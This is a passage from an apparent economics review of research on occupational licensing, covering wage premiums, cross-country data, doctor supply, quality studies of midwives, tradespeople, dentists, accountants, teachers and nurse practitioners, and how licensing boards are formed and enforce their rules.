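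Buyers may value a license for the information it provides rather than the training behind it. Blair and Chung (2025), in *Job Market Signaling Through Occupational Licensing*, found that Black men gain most from a license in occupations that bar people with felony records. The gain was especially large at small businesses and in states with "ban-the-box" laws, which limit what employers may ask about criminal records. In those occupations, employers can infer from a license that a worker has no disqualifying conviction, so the license can raise the worker's pay without making the worker any better at the job.

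Stricter requirements can even reduce the licensing premium. Le and Shah (2026), in *Occupation-Specific Education Requirements and Occupational Silos*, studied changes in the coursework that states require of certified public accountants, which took effect at different times in different states. Where states required more hours of accounting courses, accountants spent more of their careers in accounting, switched occupations less and had a smaller licensing premium. Le and Shah attribute this to narrower skills. The premium was probably smaller because accountants with fewer options outside accounting are in a weaker position to ask for higher pay. Le and Shah found no general decline in accountants' performance. Barrios studied how the same rules affected accountants' quality.

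Licensing may also affect how pay is distributed. In *Analyzing the Effects of Occupational Licensing on Earnings Inequality*, Bae, Kleiner and colleagues (2025) associate licensing with wider earnings inequality in the United States between 1983 and 2019. Over that period, the licensing premium for women and for workers without a college education fell relative to the premium for men and for college graduates.

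### Licensing in 44 countries

*Analyzing Occupational Licensing Across Nations* (Hartley and Kleiner, 2026) compiles surveys from 44 countries, including new ones in places with no earlier data. Licensed workers earned 6 to 19 percent more than comparable unlicensed workers, depending on the statistical method. The wage premium found in the United States is therefore not unique to American law. But these estimates compare individuals, which makes them more vulnerable to selection bias than comparisons between states.

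The share of workers with a license ranges from 14 percent in Denmark to 42.5 percent in India. Countries with more licensing tend to be poorer and to have weaker governance and more informal employment (work outside the tax and regulatory system). Hartley and Kleiner argue in ProMarket that this pattern fits the view that licensing mostly serves incumbents, since a policy designed to protect consumers should be most common in well-governed countries. They acknowledge that Germany, Australia and Israel are rich, well governed and heavily licensed.

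In a research brief for the Cato Institute, Hartley and Kleiner are more careful. Licensing might hold back an economy, poor countries with large informal sectors might adopt licenses to improve quality, or a tradition of heavy state control might produce both the licenses and the poverty. Their data cannot separate these explanations.

The country figures are also uncertain. Marginal Revolution's *Occupational Licensing Around the World* (2026) finds the Indian figure suspiciously high. To count as licensed, a worker had to hold a license and say the job required one. Hartley and Kleiner dropped people who said their job required a license they did not have, assuming they were confused. In India, many of them may have been working illegally, and including them would push the figure even higher. Respondents may also understand the question differently in a country where, according to Marginal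 Revolution, some 60 percent of "licensed" drivers have a fake or invalid license. Even the American figure, 28 percent, is well above the 21.6 percent the Bureau of Labor Statistics reports.

Marginal Revolution nevertheless argues that because capable states such as Denmark and Sweden license relatively little, licensing cannot exist for safety or quality. That conclusion is too strong, because those countries might protect consumers by other means, and a low average rate of licensing doesn't show whether the licenses they do have are useful.

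### The supply of doctors

Every state licenses doctors, so comparing states cannot show how licensing affects the number of doctors. *Physician Competition* (Gottlieb and Nicholson, 2026) instead examines the training places that doctors need to qualify. Between 1980 and 2025, the American population grew by 50 percent and the population over 64 by 140 percent, but first-year places at traditional medical schools grew by only 34 percent. In 2025, there were 2.3 applicants for each place. The United States has 2.7 practicing physicians per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.8 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

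Part of this shortfall began with a bad forecast. In 1981, a committee studying the question for Congress predicted a surplus of 145,000 physicians by 2000 and recommended limiting enrollment. Congress ended its subsidies to medical schools, and the number of graduates stayed almost flat until the mid-2000s. By 2005, the committee's successor was predicting a shortage of 85,000. When a license requires years of training at an approved institution, supply depends on forecasts of demand decades ahead.

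After medical school, doctors need a residency, a period of supervised hospital training. Committees made up mainly of physicians in each specialty decide whether a hospital may add places. In 2024, more than 20 percent of American medical graduates who applied only in dermatology, orthopedic surgery or plastic surgery failed to get a place through the national matching system. Average earnings that year were $680,000 in orthopedic surgery and between $265,000 and $326,000 in the primary care specialties. Longer training and harder work could explain some of the gap, but not all of it, because the best-paid specialties have many more applicants than places year after year.

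Primary care is different, because patients have alternatives to doctors. Since 1984, 27 states have allowed nurse practitioners to diagnose and treat patients independently, and schools have increased the number of nurse practitioners much faster than the number of doctors. Primary care doctors earn slightly less than lawyers after accounting for training and working hours, so restricted entry may not be raising their pay. However, lawyers also benefit from barriers to entry. Despite repeated predictions of a severe shortage, the average wait to see a family physician barely changed between 2009 (20.3 days) and 2022 (20.6 days). By 2025 it had risen to 23.5 days, compared with 31 days across all the specialties surveyed.

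A barrier to entry therefore raises pay less when the law lets others do the same work. Gottlieb and Nicholson include emerging AI tools among the possible substitutes for doctors. Whether these tools make primary care cheaper will depend partly on scope-of-practice rules, as it did with nurse practitioners.

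## Studies of quality and safety

Fewer workers and higher prices might be acceptable if licensing made the work better or safer. Most researchers who have measured quality directly found no improvement from stricter rules. But they mainly studied occupations that states already licensed, and few had enough data to detect rare disasters. The strongest evidence for licensing comes from a century ago, when many American states first required licenses for midwives.

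### Midwives, 1900 to 1940

In the early twentieth century, most American women gave birth at home, attended by one doctor or midwife. About 650 women died for every 100,000 live births. The leading cause was puerperal fever, an infection that attendants could carry from patient to patient on their hands and clothes. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) studied whether licensing midwives reduced these deaths.

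Illinois became the first state to regulate midwives in 1877, and only eight states required a license at the turn of the century. A health official in South Carolina described the typical midwife there as an elderly relative or family friend who could not write her own name and took up the work when she was too frail for anything else. Such officials were not neutral, since doctors and health departments blamed midwives for puerperal fever, and some doctors wanted to abolish midwifery. Yet studies at the time found higher death rates among doctors' patients than among those of trained midwives.

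Between 1900 and 1940, 22 states introduced a license for midwives, and many required little. Mississippi judged applicants on their character, cleanliness and intelligence, and on whether they had a reputation for calling a doctor to difficult births. South Carolina taught midwives basic hygiene and the signs of complications, then had a public health nurse supervise four deliveries. California, Washington and Wisconsin were stricter, requiring applicants to hold a diploma from a recognized school and pass a state examination. Several states also limited what midwives could do, for example by forbidding them to use forceps or give drugs.

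States passed these laws in different years, so Anderson and colleagues could compare the change in maternal deaths in a state that had just begun licensing midwives with the change over the same years elsewhere. They had death records from before and after the law for 18 states. Licensing reduced maternal mortality by 7 to 8 percent, or about 44 deaths per 100,000 births. Midwives attended about 40 percent of births before the First World War, so if the laws affected only their patients, deaths among those patients fell by about 18 percent.

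The evidence suggests that licensing midwives reduced maternal deaths, rather than other public health improvements states might have made at the same time. Maternal deaths did not start to fall before the laws took effect. The laws also had no detectable effect on deaths from tetanus or from bacterial infections unrelated to childbirth, which should have fallen if hygiene was improving everywhere. Doctors and midwives sometimes hid maternal deaths under other diagnoses, such as kidney inflammation, but recorded deaths from those causes did not rise. Maternal deaths fell by about 9 percent in towns, where officials enforced the laws more strictly, and by less than half that in the countryside.

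The weakest laws, which required only basic instruction, cut deaths by about 5 percent. Laws that added an examination did no better. Requiring a diploma seemed to more than double the effect, but that estimate is so imprecise that the diploma may have added no benefit.

This is good evidence that the laws saved lives, but it cannot separate the effect of the license from that of the instruction that came with it. A state that taught every midwife to wash her hands, without banning anyone from practice, might have saved many of the same women. The laws do not seem to have reduced the number of professional midwives, which if anything rose slightly, although the census missed many of the untrained women the laws were meant to exclude.

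### Home repairs and customer ratings

For most occupations, researchers have no measure of quality as clear as a death certificate, so many use customer ratings. *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2020) uses records of more than a million requests from a website where customers describe a job, such as fixing a shower, and professionals bid for it. Customers see each bidder's price and reviews, and a badge if the website has verified the bidder's license.

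After professionals uploaded a license, they typically waited about six days for the website to check it and display a badge. The length of the wait did not depend on who they were, so comparing their bids just before and just after the badge appeared isolated the effect of showing customers the license. The badge made no detectable difference to their chance of getting the job, although the comparison could have missed a change of about one percentage point, which matters somewhat when customers accept only 7 percent of bids. A first review raised the chance by 2.8 points. A more precise analysis of all the bids also found that customers cared about ratings and prices but hardly at all about the badge.

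Farronato and colleagues also surveyed about 5,200 people who had recently hired someone for home improvements. Fewer than 1 percent mentioned licensing among their three main reasons for choosing that person, and 37 percent did not know whether the law required a license for the job. Customers might ignore licenses because they think they are worthless, or because they assume the state has already removed anyone dangerous. In the version published in 2024, Farronato and colleagues report some evidence that customers treat licenses and reviews as substitutes.

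To test whether licensing laws improve the quality of work, researchers scored each state's rules for an occupation on fees, exams, schooling, experience and other requirements. Oregon's rules for pest controllers, who must be 18, pay $206 and pass two exams, are near the average. Rhode Island's rules for plumbers, who must be 22, pay $737, pass two exams and have five years of experience, are about one standard deviation (a typical-sized difference between rules) stricter. Rules that were stricter by this amount reduced the number of bids by 2.2 percent and raised the prices customers paid by 3.2 percent. Customers gave no more five-star reviews and were no more likely to use the bidding website again.

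About 48 percent of recorded hires led to a five-star review, and the estimate is precise enough to rule out an increase of more than about one percentage point. There was only weak evidence of better reviews for jobs likely to cost over $1,000, and prices for those jobs also rose the most. Farronato and colleagues excluded occupations in states that had no state-level rules for them, so their results compare strict licenses with lenient ones and do not show what would happen if a state abolished a license.

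Plemmons, Deyo and Rhine (2026), in *The Industry Costs and Benefits of Occupational Licensing*, studied 38 occupations and 15 million American businesses. Counties had fewer businesses per person in licensed industries, and ratings were generally no higher and sometimes lower. The Institute for Humane Studies, a libertarian organization at George Mason University, funded the work. The study's strength is its breadth, but it relies on ordinary regression, so other differences between places could affect the results.

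The Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm that sues governments over licensing rules, used Yelp ratings to compare businesses on either side of state borders. For interior designers, locksmiths, manicurists and tree trimmers, it compared states that required a license with neighbors that did not. Every state licenses barbers and cosmetologists, so for those it compared strict states with lenient ones. Seven of the nine comparisons showed no significant difference. In the other two, cosmetologists in New York had better ratings than those in Connecticut and New Jersey, where the requirements are heavier. The institute used the results to argue that lawmakers should repeal unnecessary licenses. It has an obvious interest in this result, but comparing neighboring areas is a reasonable method, and researchers using other data have found similar results.

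The more serious problem is that ratings reflect only the quality that buyers can judge, while a license is, in theory, most useful when they can't judge quality. A homeowner can tell whether an electrician was punctual, polite and tidy, but probably not whether the wiring behind the wall is safe. Farronato and colleagues give the example of a roofer who ignores basic safety measures, which the customer may discover only when it is too late to leave a review.

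Ratings also tend to bunch near the top of the scale. The average bidder on the home-services website had 4.7 stars out of five, which leaves little room for good work to stand out. People who pay more may also expect more, so a better job at a higher price can get the same rating. Ratings leave out people who couldn't afford the service and third parties harmed by the work, such as a neighbor whose house catches fire.

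These studies are still useful evidence about manicurists and interior designers, because customers can see most of what they are paying for. If licensing improved manicures in ways that mattered to customers, some of the improvement should show up in the ratings. Equal ratings are much weaker evidence that licensing doesn't improve electricians' work, because customers can see less of it.

### Dentists, accountants and teachers

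The economists Morris Kleiner and Robert Kudrle measured quality by dental health rather than customer opinion. They used Air Force records to compare new recruits who had lived in states with stricter or more lenient licensing of dentists. They classified a state as strict if fewer than 80 percent of applicants passed its dental exam and it did not readily accept dentists licensed elsewhere. In lenient states, more than 90 percent passed.

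Recruits from states with strict dental licensing had no better teeth than other recruits. But according to NBER's *Tough Licensing of Dentists Does Not Improve Dental Health* (1997), a summary of the working paper, moving from the most lenient rules to the strictest raised dental prices by 14 to 16 percent. Dentists in strict states also earned 10 percent more. The final version of the paper is Kleiner and Kudrle (2000), *Does Regulation Affect Economic Outcomes?*.

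The recruits' teeth are a better measure than ratings because they include people who rarely saw a dentist. If strict rules produce better fillings but make some families skip checkups, dental health reflects both effects. However, recruits are young and their teeth also depend on diet and fluoride, so a small effect could be hard to detect. Every state required dentists to have a license, so these results provide little evidence about the effects of letting untrained people pull teeth.

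Accountants provide a cleaner test of extra schooling. At different times, states raised the requirement for certified public accountants from 120 to 150 credit hours, which added about a fifth year of college. *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality* (Barrios 2022) used the differences in timing to compare accountants who qualified under the new rule with those who did not have to meet it. Fewer people entered the profession, and the rule deterred strong candidates as well as weak ones. Those who qualified under it did no better on the available labor market measures, such as promotion. They left public accounting at similar rates, and their writing was about as good.

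The extra hours do not have to be in accounting, which may explain why they made so little difference. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Reducing a Barrier to Entry* describes a study in which lowering the requirement to 120 hours increased first-time exam candidates by about 25 percent without changing pass rates or scores. *Occupational Licensing and Minority Participation in Professional Labor Markets* (2023) reports that the fifth-year requirement reduced entry by 13 percent more among minority candidates than among others, partly because of differences in family income. None of these studies measures whether the rule leads accountants to miss fewer frauds, which would be the most direct test of its value to the public.

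In the 1990s and 2000s, some states raised their licensing requirements for teachers to exclude weak candidates, while others lowered them to attract strong candidates who had better-paid alternatives. Both policies make sense in theory, since a harder license can keep out both weak and strong candidates. Average teacher quality could therefore change little even if both effects occurred.

Larsen, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Occupational Licensing Stringency on the Teacher Quality Distribution*, looked at weak and strong candidates separately. They recorded 37 kinds of requirements in each state from 1991 to 2007 and combined them with surveys of 26,280 teachers. They measured a teacher's academic ability by the average score on the SAT, a college entrance exam, of freshmen at the college the teacher attended. When rules became stricter by one standard deviation, this measure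 rose by 0.14 standard deviations at the 10th percentile of secondary school teachers. It did not change significantly at the average or the 90th percentile, and elementary school teachers were unaffected.

The improvement came from requiring courses in subjects such as math, English and science. Exams and background checks showed no clear benefit. Teachers from better colleges do not necessarily teach better, though, and Larsen warned in SIEPR's *Teacher licensing laws keep out least qualified teachers* that the study does not measure how much students learn. Larsen's earlier version, *Occupational Licensing and Quality*, reported that student test scores also rose under stricter rules, mostly in richer districts. The later study replaced that version and focuses on who becomes a teacher.

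Texas offers more direct evidence about students. After the state relaxed its training requirements for teachers, a large industry of for-profit training programs grew up. Deneault and Riehl (2026), in *Should States Reduce Teacher Licensing Requirements?*, found that teachers from these programs quit more often and improved their students' test scores less than teachers with standard training. But the programs also produced many more certified teachers, so schools hired fewer uncertified ones, whose results were even worse. The two effects canceled out, and student achievement did not change overall. A comparison of only the for-profit and standard programs would have wrongly suggested that looser rules harmed students.

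Texas also made its certification exam for elementary teachers harder. *Disparate Impacts of Teacher Certification Exams* (Deneault, Riehl and Zou, 2026) found that this reduced the share of new teachers from underrepresented minorities but did not significantly improve teaching or student achievement. Some applicants who fail a harder test would have taught well, and schools still have to fill the jobs they would have taken.

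### Nurse practitioners and doctors

Most studies of scope-of-practice rules have found no harm from giving more independence to nurse practitioners, who have less training than doctors. According to Anderson and colleagues, Markowitz and colleagues found that requiring a doctor to supervise nurse-midwives had no detectable effect on birth weight, length of pregnancy or birth injuries, but made cesarean sections more likely.

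Farronato and colleagues also cite a study by Kleiner and colleagues of laws that forbid nurse practitioners to prescribe controlled drugs. The study found no relation between these laws and infant mortality, but children's checkups cost more where the laws applied. Infant mortality is a poor measure of the laws' effect on quality, since few infants' lives depend on whether a nurse practitioner can prescribe a controlled drug. In two other studies they mention, more independence for nurses improved care, but those studies measured patients' access to care rather than the skill of the person treating them.

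*The Productivity of Professions* (Chan and Chen, 2022) compared the care given by nurse practitioners and doctors. It used records from emergency departments run by the Veterans Health Administration, which had recently allowed nurse practitioners to work without a doctor's supervision. Patients who saw a doctor might have been sicker, which would make a simple comparison misleading, so the study relied on nearly random variation in who treated each patient. The data covered 1.1 million cases in 44 departments, with 156 nurse practitioners and 1,348 doctors, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Productivity varies between physicians and NPs, economists suggest*.

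In a 2022 draft, Chan and Chen estimated that seeing a nurse practitioner in the emergency department lengthened the patient's stay by 11 percent, raised the cost of care by 7 percent, and increased preventable hospitalizations over the next 30 days by 20 percent. The American Medical Association's *Author of landmark study on NPs in ED* presents these figures as clear evidence that nurse practitioners provide worse emergency care. The association represents doctors, who compete with nurse practitioners for this work.

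In the current version, Chan and Chen find that the gap between nurse practitioners and physicians depends on how complex and severe the case is, and that differences within each profession are even larger than the difference between them. A randomly chosen nurse practitioner performs better than a randomly chosen physician 38 percent of the time. The figure would be 50 percent if the professions were equally good. A medical license therefore predicts performance to some extent, but is a poor guide to which of two people will provide better care.

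These results do not necessarily contradict the studies of state laws. Chan and Chen compared nurse practitioners with doctors treating patients who had already reached an emergency department. A law that gives nurse practitioners more independence also affects people who would otherwise wait a month for an appointment or never get one. Those people might do slightly worse with a nurse practitioner than with a doctor but still much better than with no care. Similarly, the Texas teachers replaced even weaker ones. For emergencies that a doctor is available to treat, Chan and Chen's comparison is more relevant, although it included only 156 nurse practitioners in one health system.

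### Harm that is rare, delayed or falls on others

Suppose an electrician's mistake causes a fatal fire once in 100,000 jobs, and licensing halves the risk. A researcher who observes 500,000 jobs without licensing and 500,000 with it should expect about five fatal fires in the first group and two or three in the second.

That difference is too small to distinguish from luck. When events are rare and independent, the variance of each count (the square of its standard deviation) is about equal to its expected value. The standard deviation of the difference is therefore √(5 + 2.5), or about 2.7 fires, which is more than the expected difference of 2.5. In almost a quarter of such studies, the licensed group would have at least as many fires as the unlicensed group, even though licensing halves the risk. The researcher would need about 4.7 million jobs in each group for an 80 percent chance of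 detecting the effect at the usual 5 percent significance level.

The same calculation shows why it was possible to detect the effect of the midwifery laws:

| Harm and sample size per group | Expected cases without a license | Expected cases with a license | Difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal fires, 500,000 jobs | 5 | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| Fatal fires, 4.7 million jobs | 47 | 23.5 | 2.8 |
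| Maternal deaths, 500,000 births | 3,240 | 3,000 | 3.0 |

Licensing midwives reduced the risk of death in childbirth by only 7 percent, compared with a 50 percent reduction in the risk of fire in the electrician example, but these deaths were more than 600 times as common as the fires. Other differences between states make the problem harder in real data than in this table.

Farronato and colleagues had customer-satisfaction data for 122,530 hires, which is a large number for a study of reviews, but a disaster that happens once in 100,000 jobs would happen only about once in that many hires. They acknowledge that they might miss extremely rare but serious mistakes, and they do not present their results as evidence that strict rules fail to improve safety.

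A safety benefit can be large even if customer reviews don't detect it. If each fire does $10 million of harm, halving the risk is worth $50 per job. Rules one standard deviation stricter raised prices by about $8, compared with an average price of $239 for a completed job on the website. Strict rules could therefore be worth several times what they cost customers, or they could do nothing, and the reviews might look the same in either case.

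This does not mean regulators should assume the benefit exists. Stricter rules can also cause rare disasters, for example when a homeowner who can't afford a licensed electrician does the wiring without one and it starts a fire. That fire would not appear in the licensed electricians' record, so a study has to count all the fires in a state, whoever did the work, to find out whether the rule made people safer.

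Delayed harm is a different problem, because more data from the same month would not reveal it. A poor roof may not fail for several years, and by then the owner may have sold the house. Chan and Chen could follow patients for 30 days, which is long enough to detect many mistakes in emergency care but not, say, a missed early cancer. Over longer periods, it also becomes harder to tell who was responsible. Anderson and colleagues note that this is a major difficulty in modern medicine, where many specialists may treat the same patient. With the midwives, one attendant was usually responsible for the birth, and the official count included deaths up to 42 days later.

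Insurance premiums are another possible measure, since insurers combine claims from many practitioners over many years. The Institute for Justice lists a 1986 study by Young, which found no effect of licensing rules on accountants' premiums, and a 1978 study by Holen, which had mixed results for dentists' malpractice premiums and patients' dental health. Premiums can reflect accidents too rare to show up in a survey, but they leave out harm for which nobody sues.

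### Where licensing has improved quality

The Institute for Justice classified 29 earlier studies of licensing and quality, and counted five that found a positive effect, three a negative effect, nine mixed results and 12 no effect. Licensing does not have a good record here, but a simple count gives a study of florists the same weight as one of maternal deaths, and treats a failure to detect an effect as evidence that there is none. Of the five positive studies, three concern real estate agents and measure quality by complaints or disciplinary actions. The other two are Anderson and colleagues' work on midwives and a study of teachers in New York City.

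The clearest gains have come where many practitioners started with little or no training. Many midwives had never been taught hygiene before the midwifery laws, so a few lessons could prevent deaths. Stricter coursework rules for teachers likewise affected the low end of teacher quality but hardly changed the average. Requiring a fifth year of college for accountants, who already had four, brought no measurable improvement.

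The seriousness of the harm matters too. The midwifery laws prevented deaths, so even a 7 percent reduction was valuable. Kleiner and Soltas's extrapolation suggests that buyers gain most in occupations that every state licenses, such as medicine. For barbers, manicurists and interior designers, the worst outcomes are usually much less serious, and stricter rules have not produced better ratings.

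Basic requirements that teach something relevant to the job have worked better than long or general ones. Even the least demanding midwifery laws reduced deaths, and adding an examination did not clearly reduce them further. Requiring teachers to take courses in academic subjects raised the minimum standard, while other requirements did not. Strict dental exams and an extra year of college in any subject raised prices or reduced entry without a visible gain in quality.

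This pattern is plausible, but it depends heavily on the evidence about midwives. Researchers know of few other cases in which a dangerous occupation went from no rules to a license while someone kept good records of the harm. Anderson and colleagues mention an earlier study by Law and Kim that linked stricter licensing of physicians to fewer maternal deaths, but it had only two years of data on those deaths. Most of the discouraging results come from small changes to existing licenses, and many rely on ratings. They are a good reason to doubt that another year of training will help a profession that already requires several, but a weak basis for removing all entry requirements from work that can kill people.

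## Who writes and enforces licensing rules

American states have licensed some jobs to protect the public and others to serve people already in the trade. If licenses do the most good in dangerous work, a legislature that cared only about the public would license surgeons long before barbers, however hard the barbers lobbied. The best evidence on why states regulated some jobs and not others comes from Carollo and colleagues, who studied the question using their historical database of licensing laws.

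### Risk and the timing of laws

The researchers scored occupations on three features that might justify a license. "Criticality" combines how serious a mistake would be with how often and how freely the worker makes decisions. Complexity is a rough measure of how hard it is for a customer to judge the work. The third is how much the worker deals with people in person. The scores rely on written descriptions of each job's tasks rather than workers' own ratings, because workers might call a job risky because it is licensed. The same method works on government job dictionaries from 1939 and 1977, so a plumber's job in 1939 can be compared with a plumber's job today on the same scale.

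In 2020, the 48 states in the study regulated, on average, about 17 percent of the occupations it covered. States were 7 percentage points more likely to regulate an occupation that scored one standard deviation higher on criticality or complexity, and 9 points more likely to regulate one that scored that much higher on personal contact. They also tended to regulate riskier and more complex occupations earlier. Barbers and cosmetologists are the main exception, since every state licenses them even though they score below average on both risk and complexity. Between 1900 and 1950, states regulated less and less risky occupations, until the newly regulated ones were no riskier than the average job, but this trend reversed after 1950.

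The choice between a license and a milder rule also roughly follows what economic theory would recommend. As of 2020, states tended to license work that was both risky and complex, certify work that was complex but not risky, and register work that was risky but not complex. But the 2020 data contain 6,173 state licensing policies and only 185 registration and 92 certification policies.

### Competition from immigrants

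Risk is only part of the explanation. Millions of Europeans moved to the United States between 1870 and 1940, and many entered trades that states had not yet regulated. If incumbents seek licenses to keep competitors out, states should have licensed trades sooner where immigrants competed most with native-born workers. Simply comparing trades with many and few immigrants can't test this, because immigrants chose where to live and what work to do. A city that is building many houses might both attract immigrant plumbers and pass a plumbing law.

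Carollo and colleagues therefore replaced the actual number of new immigrants in each trade with a prediction. Suppose 100,000 people arrive from Italy over five years, 20 percent of earlier Italian immigrants live in New York, and 1 percent of Italian immigrants in other states work as barbers. The prediction is 200 new Italian barbers in New York, regardless of how well New York's barbers are doing. They added up the predictions for every country of origin and divided the total by the number of native-born barbers in New York. The result is a measure of competition that a local boom in barbering is unlikely to have caused.

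One more predicted immigrant per native-born worker raised the probability that a state would regulate the trade by about 11 percentage points, relative to other states that had not yet done so. For licenses alone, the increase was 13 points. An influx of that size would double a trade made up entirely of native-born workers. At the same rate, one immigrant for every ten native-born workers would raise the probability by only about one point. The effect fell to 2 to 3 points when immigration was counted over ten years instead of five.

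After a state regulated a trade, predicted growth in the number of immigrant workers matched actual growth less closely, which suggests that the rules kept some immigrants out. Many statutes of the time required citizenship or knowledge of English. According to a historian quoted in the study, the citizenship requirement helped protect America's young accounting profession from British competitors when Wisconsin passed its accountancy law in 1913.

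This is good evidence that competition led to regulation, but weaker evidence about who wanted the regulation. Legislators who disliked immigrants could have produced the same pattern without prompting from the trade. Customers may also have found it harder to judge newcomers who had trained abroad.

### Professional associations

The evidence on professional associations suggests more directly that the trades themselves sought licensing. Nurses formed state associations in different years, and these associations often worked on a registration law first. In 1906, Maryland's nursing association reported that 12 of the 21 state societies had already won such a law and that the others meant to keep trying.

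Carollo and colleagues collected the founding dates of 411 state associations in nine occupations, including physicians, lawyers, accountants and real estate brokers. They then ran an event study, which lines up states by years before or after an event instead of by calendar year. For each occupation, they compared states that had just gained an association with states that had none at the time. The two groups were on similar paths before the founding. Within five years of the founding, the probability of regulation had risen by over 20 percentage points in the states with a new association, then leveled off.

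The researchers dated the founding of national associations for 61 occupations and found no such effect. State associations of civil engineers had no such effect either, and their national society at first opposed licensing and fought bills in several states. The engineers' case makes the result more convincing, because organizing a profession had no effect on regulation when the organization didn't want it.

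However, practitioners may found an association because they have already decided to seek a licensing law. In that case, the founding is the first step in the campaign rather than its cause, but the campaign still came from the profession.

Most of this evidence is also old. Since 1980, the party in power has predicted new licensing laws better than the size of the occupation has. Democratic state governments have been more likely to regulate, and Republican ones less likely. The federal government also essentially forced states to license several occupations, including commercial drivers and mortgage loan originators. Trades may therefore have had less influence on recent licensing laws than on older ones.

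### "A little of each"

A self-interested campaign can still produce a useful law. Many of the doctors who blamed midwives for puerperal fever were competing with them for patients, but licensing midwives saved lives.

Carollo and colleagues explain this with a model in which a politician cares about support from associations and, to some degree, about everyone else's welfare. A license can raise incumbents' pay by keeping others out or by making customers value the service more. An association therefore prefers a rule that customers value to an equally restrictive one that they don't. This makes useful licenses easier to win support for, even if the politician cares nothing for the public. The theory is milder than Stigler's, in which an industry acquires regulation mainly for its own benefit.

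An association will keep asking for stricter rules until they cost its members more than they bring in. If members are exempt, or can meet the standard more cheaply than newcomers can, the association will keep asking well after stricter rules have stopped benefiting the public. The model therefore predicts that states will license the right occupations more often than the wrong ones, but will usually set the standards too high.

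The researchers end with a story, which they warn may not be true, from a 1952 report by the Council of State Governments. Representatives of a trade asked a governor to support a licensing bill, and the governor asked whether they wanted to protect the public or to create a monopoly. Their spokesman smiled and said, "we're interested in a little of each."

### From registration to license

States eventually turned more than half of their certification and registration laws into licensing laws. There were few repeals, and legislatures voted for only a fraction of them. The rest came from court decisions or from expiration dates written into the law.

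Registration may lead to licensing, or a trade that wants a license may accept registration first. Carollo and colleagues tried to separate these two possibilities by comparing states that already registered an occupation with states that did not, while accounting for the size of the occupation, the laws of neighboring states and state politics. Before 1940, the average chance that a state would license an unlicensed occupation in a given year was about 1.5 percent. A registration law added 2 percentage points to that chance, and a certification law added 0.9. A plausible reason is that a state that already has an office, a list of practitioners and a source of fees can add a stricter rule cheaply.

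The effect has faded. From 1941 to 1979, registration added 0.7 points and certification had no detectable effect. Since 1980, neither has had a statistically significant effect, although the estimate for registration is too imprecise to rule out an effect about as large as the mid-century one. So most precedents for a registry of AI developers turning into a license date from before computers were common.

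### Who sits on the boards

A legislature usually writes only the outline of a license and leaves the details to a licensing board. *Foxes at the Henhouse* (Allensworth 2017) studied all 1,790 boards in the United States. According to the Cato Institute, statutes require about 85 percent of boards to have a majority from the occupation they regulate. *Choosing the Gatekeepers* (Slivinski 2022), a report for the Pacific Legal Foundation, a libertarian law firm, found 96 cases in 23 states in which a professional association chooses the pool of candidates for board seats.

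State law required six of the eight members of North Carolina's dental board to be practicing dentists, elected by the state's other dentists. Hygienists elected the seventh member, and the governor appointed one consumer. No public official could remove an elected member.

Dentists in the state began whitening teeth in the 1990s, and by 2003 other businesses were doing it for less. Dentists complained to the board. According to the Supreme Court's opinion, most of the complaints were about the low prices, and few warned of harm to customers. The board put a dentist in charge of the investigation, and its hygienist and consumer members did not take part. Most board members at the time earned substantial fees from whitening teeth.

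The statute did not mention teeth whitening. The board could have proposed a formal rule, which an independent commission would have reviewed, or asked a court to stop the businesses offering it. Instead, from 2006, it sent at least 47 letters ordering businesses to stop, often with a warning that practicing dentistry without a license is a crime. It also suggested that shopping malls consider expelling whitening kiosks, and the competitors left the market.

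The Federal Trade Commission brought an antitrust case against the board in 2010. The commission found no good safety reason for the letters, and cited "a wealth of evidence" that whitening by non-dentists is safe. The board argued that it was immune from antitrust law because it was a state agency. In 2015, the Supreme Court ruled against the board by six votes to three, holding that a board controlled by people active in the market it regulates is immune only if the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must not be in the same market, must actually review the substance of the board's decisions rather than just have the power to do so, and must be able to veto or change them.

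The Court was concerned that professional ethics and private interest can blend in ways that are hard to notice, even for the person involved. It did not accuse the dentists of bad faith or forbid states to put practitioners in charge.

Justice Alito's dissent contains the best short defense of such boards. States have staffed medical and dental boards with practitioners since they first created them. A dental board made up of accountants would be less likely to favor dentists, but it would know little about dentistry. Alito also pointed out that an industry can capture a regulator in many ways, and asked why courts should look only at who sits on the board. This objection is fair, because a board with no dentists might still depend on dentists for information, and its members might hope to work for them later.

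### Complaints about unlicensed work

Other licensing boards seem to have priorities similar to the dental board's. Allensworth, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, read a year of disciplinary decisions by several boards in Tennessee. In an interview for the Hoover Institution's *The Licensing Racket, And How To Fix It* (2026), Allensworth said that some boards were ten times more likely to act on a complaint about unlicensed work than on a customer's complaint about the kind of misconduct that supposedly justified the license. The boards for auctioneers and alarm installers, for example, tended to dismiss allegations of fraud as business disputes. The complaints about unlicensed work usually came from license holders.

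Part of that gap may exist because unlicensed practice is easier to prove than fraud. A board can check whether someone has a license in a minute, while a claim of fraud may come down to one person's word against another's. But ease of proof doesn't explain why the complaints came from competitors, or why boards block work that pet owners already do themselves. Allensworth watched Tennessee's veterinary board stop veterinary technicians from offering a pet-sitting service that would have included giving medication at home.

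Law has the best data on who complains about unlicensed practice. In the 1970s, a legal aid office in New Haven, Connecticut, prepared a do-it-yourself divorce kit, and local bar officials threatened to file charges of unauthorized practice of law. Lawyers were charging the equivalent of $2,000 to $3,000 for three forms and a hearing that lasted four minutes on average. Deborah Rhode, then an intern in the office, later studied how states enforce these rules. *Protecting the Profession or the Public?* (Rhode and Ricca, 2014) reports a survey of enforcement officials in 42 states and the District of Columbia.

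In 42 percent of the jurisdictions that answered the question, lawyers filed at least half of the complaints. Consumers filed less than half in 74 percent. Lawyers are a major source of complaints, and in many places the main one, but the survey doesn't show that they file most complaints nationwide. Sixty-nine percent of officials could not recall a serious injury in the past year. Nearly all who recalled one described immigration fraud, typically involving someone who paid a large sum and got nothing for it. Even so, 84 percent of officials called unauthorized practice a threat to the public, and 78 percent a threat to lawyers.

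Some officials defended their approach. Utah's bar counsel said that unauthorized practice is unauthorized no matter why someone reports it. New Mexico's bar counsel said that the bar hears about cases only when they go very badly. That could mean that officials miss many smaller harms, or that most unlicensed help is fine. New Hampshire's consumer protection chief knew of some cases in which unlicensed help had been useful and none in which it had caused harm.

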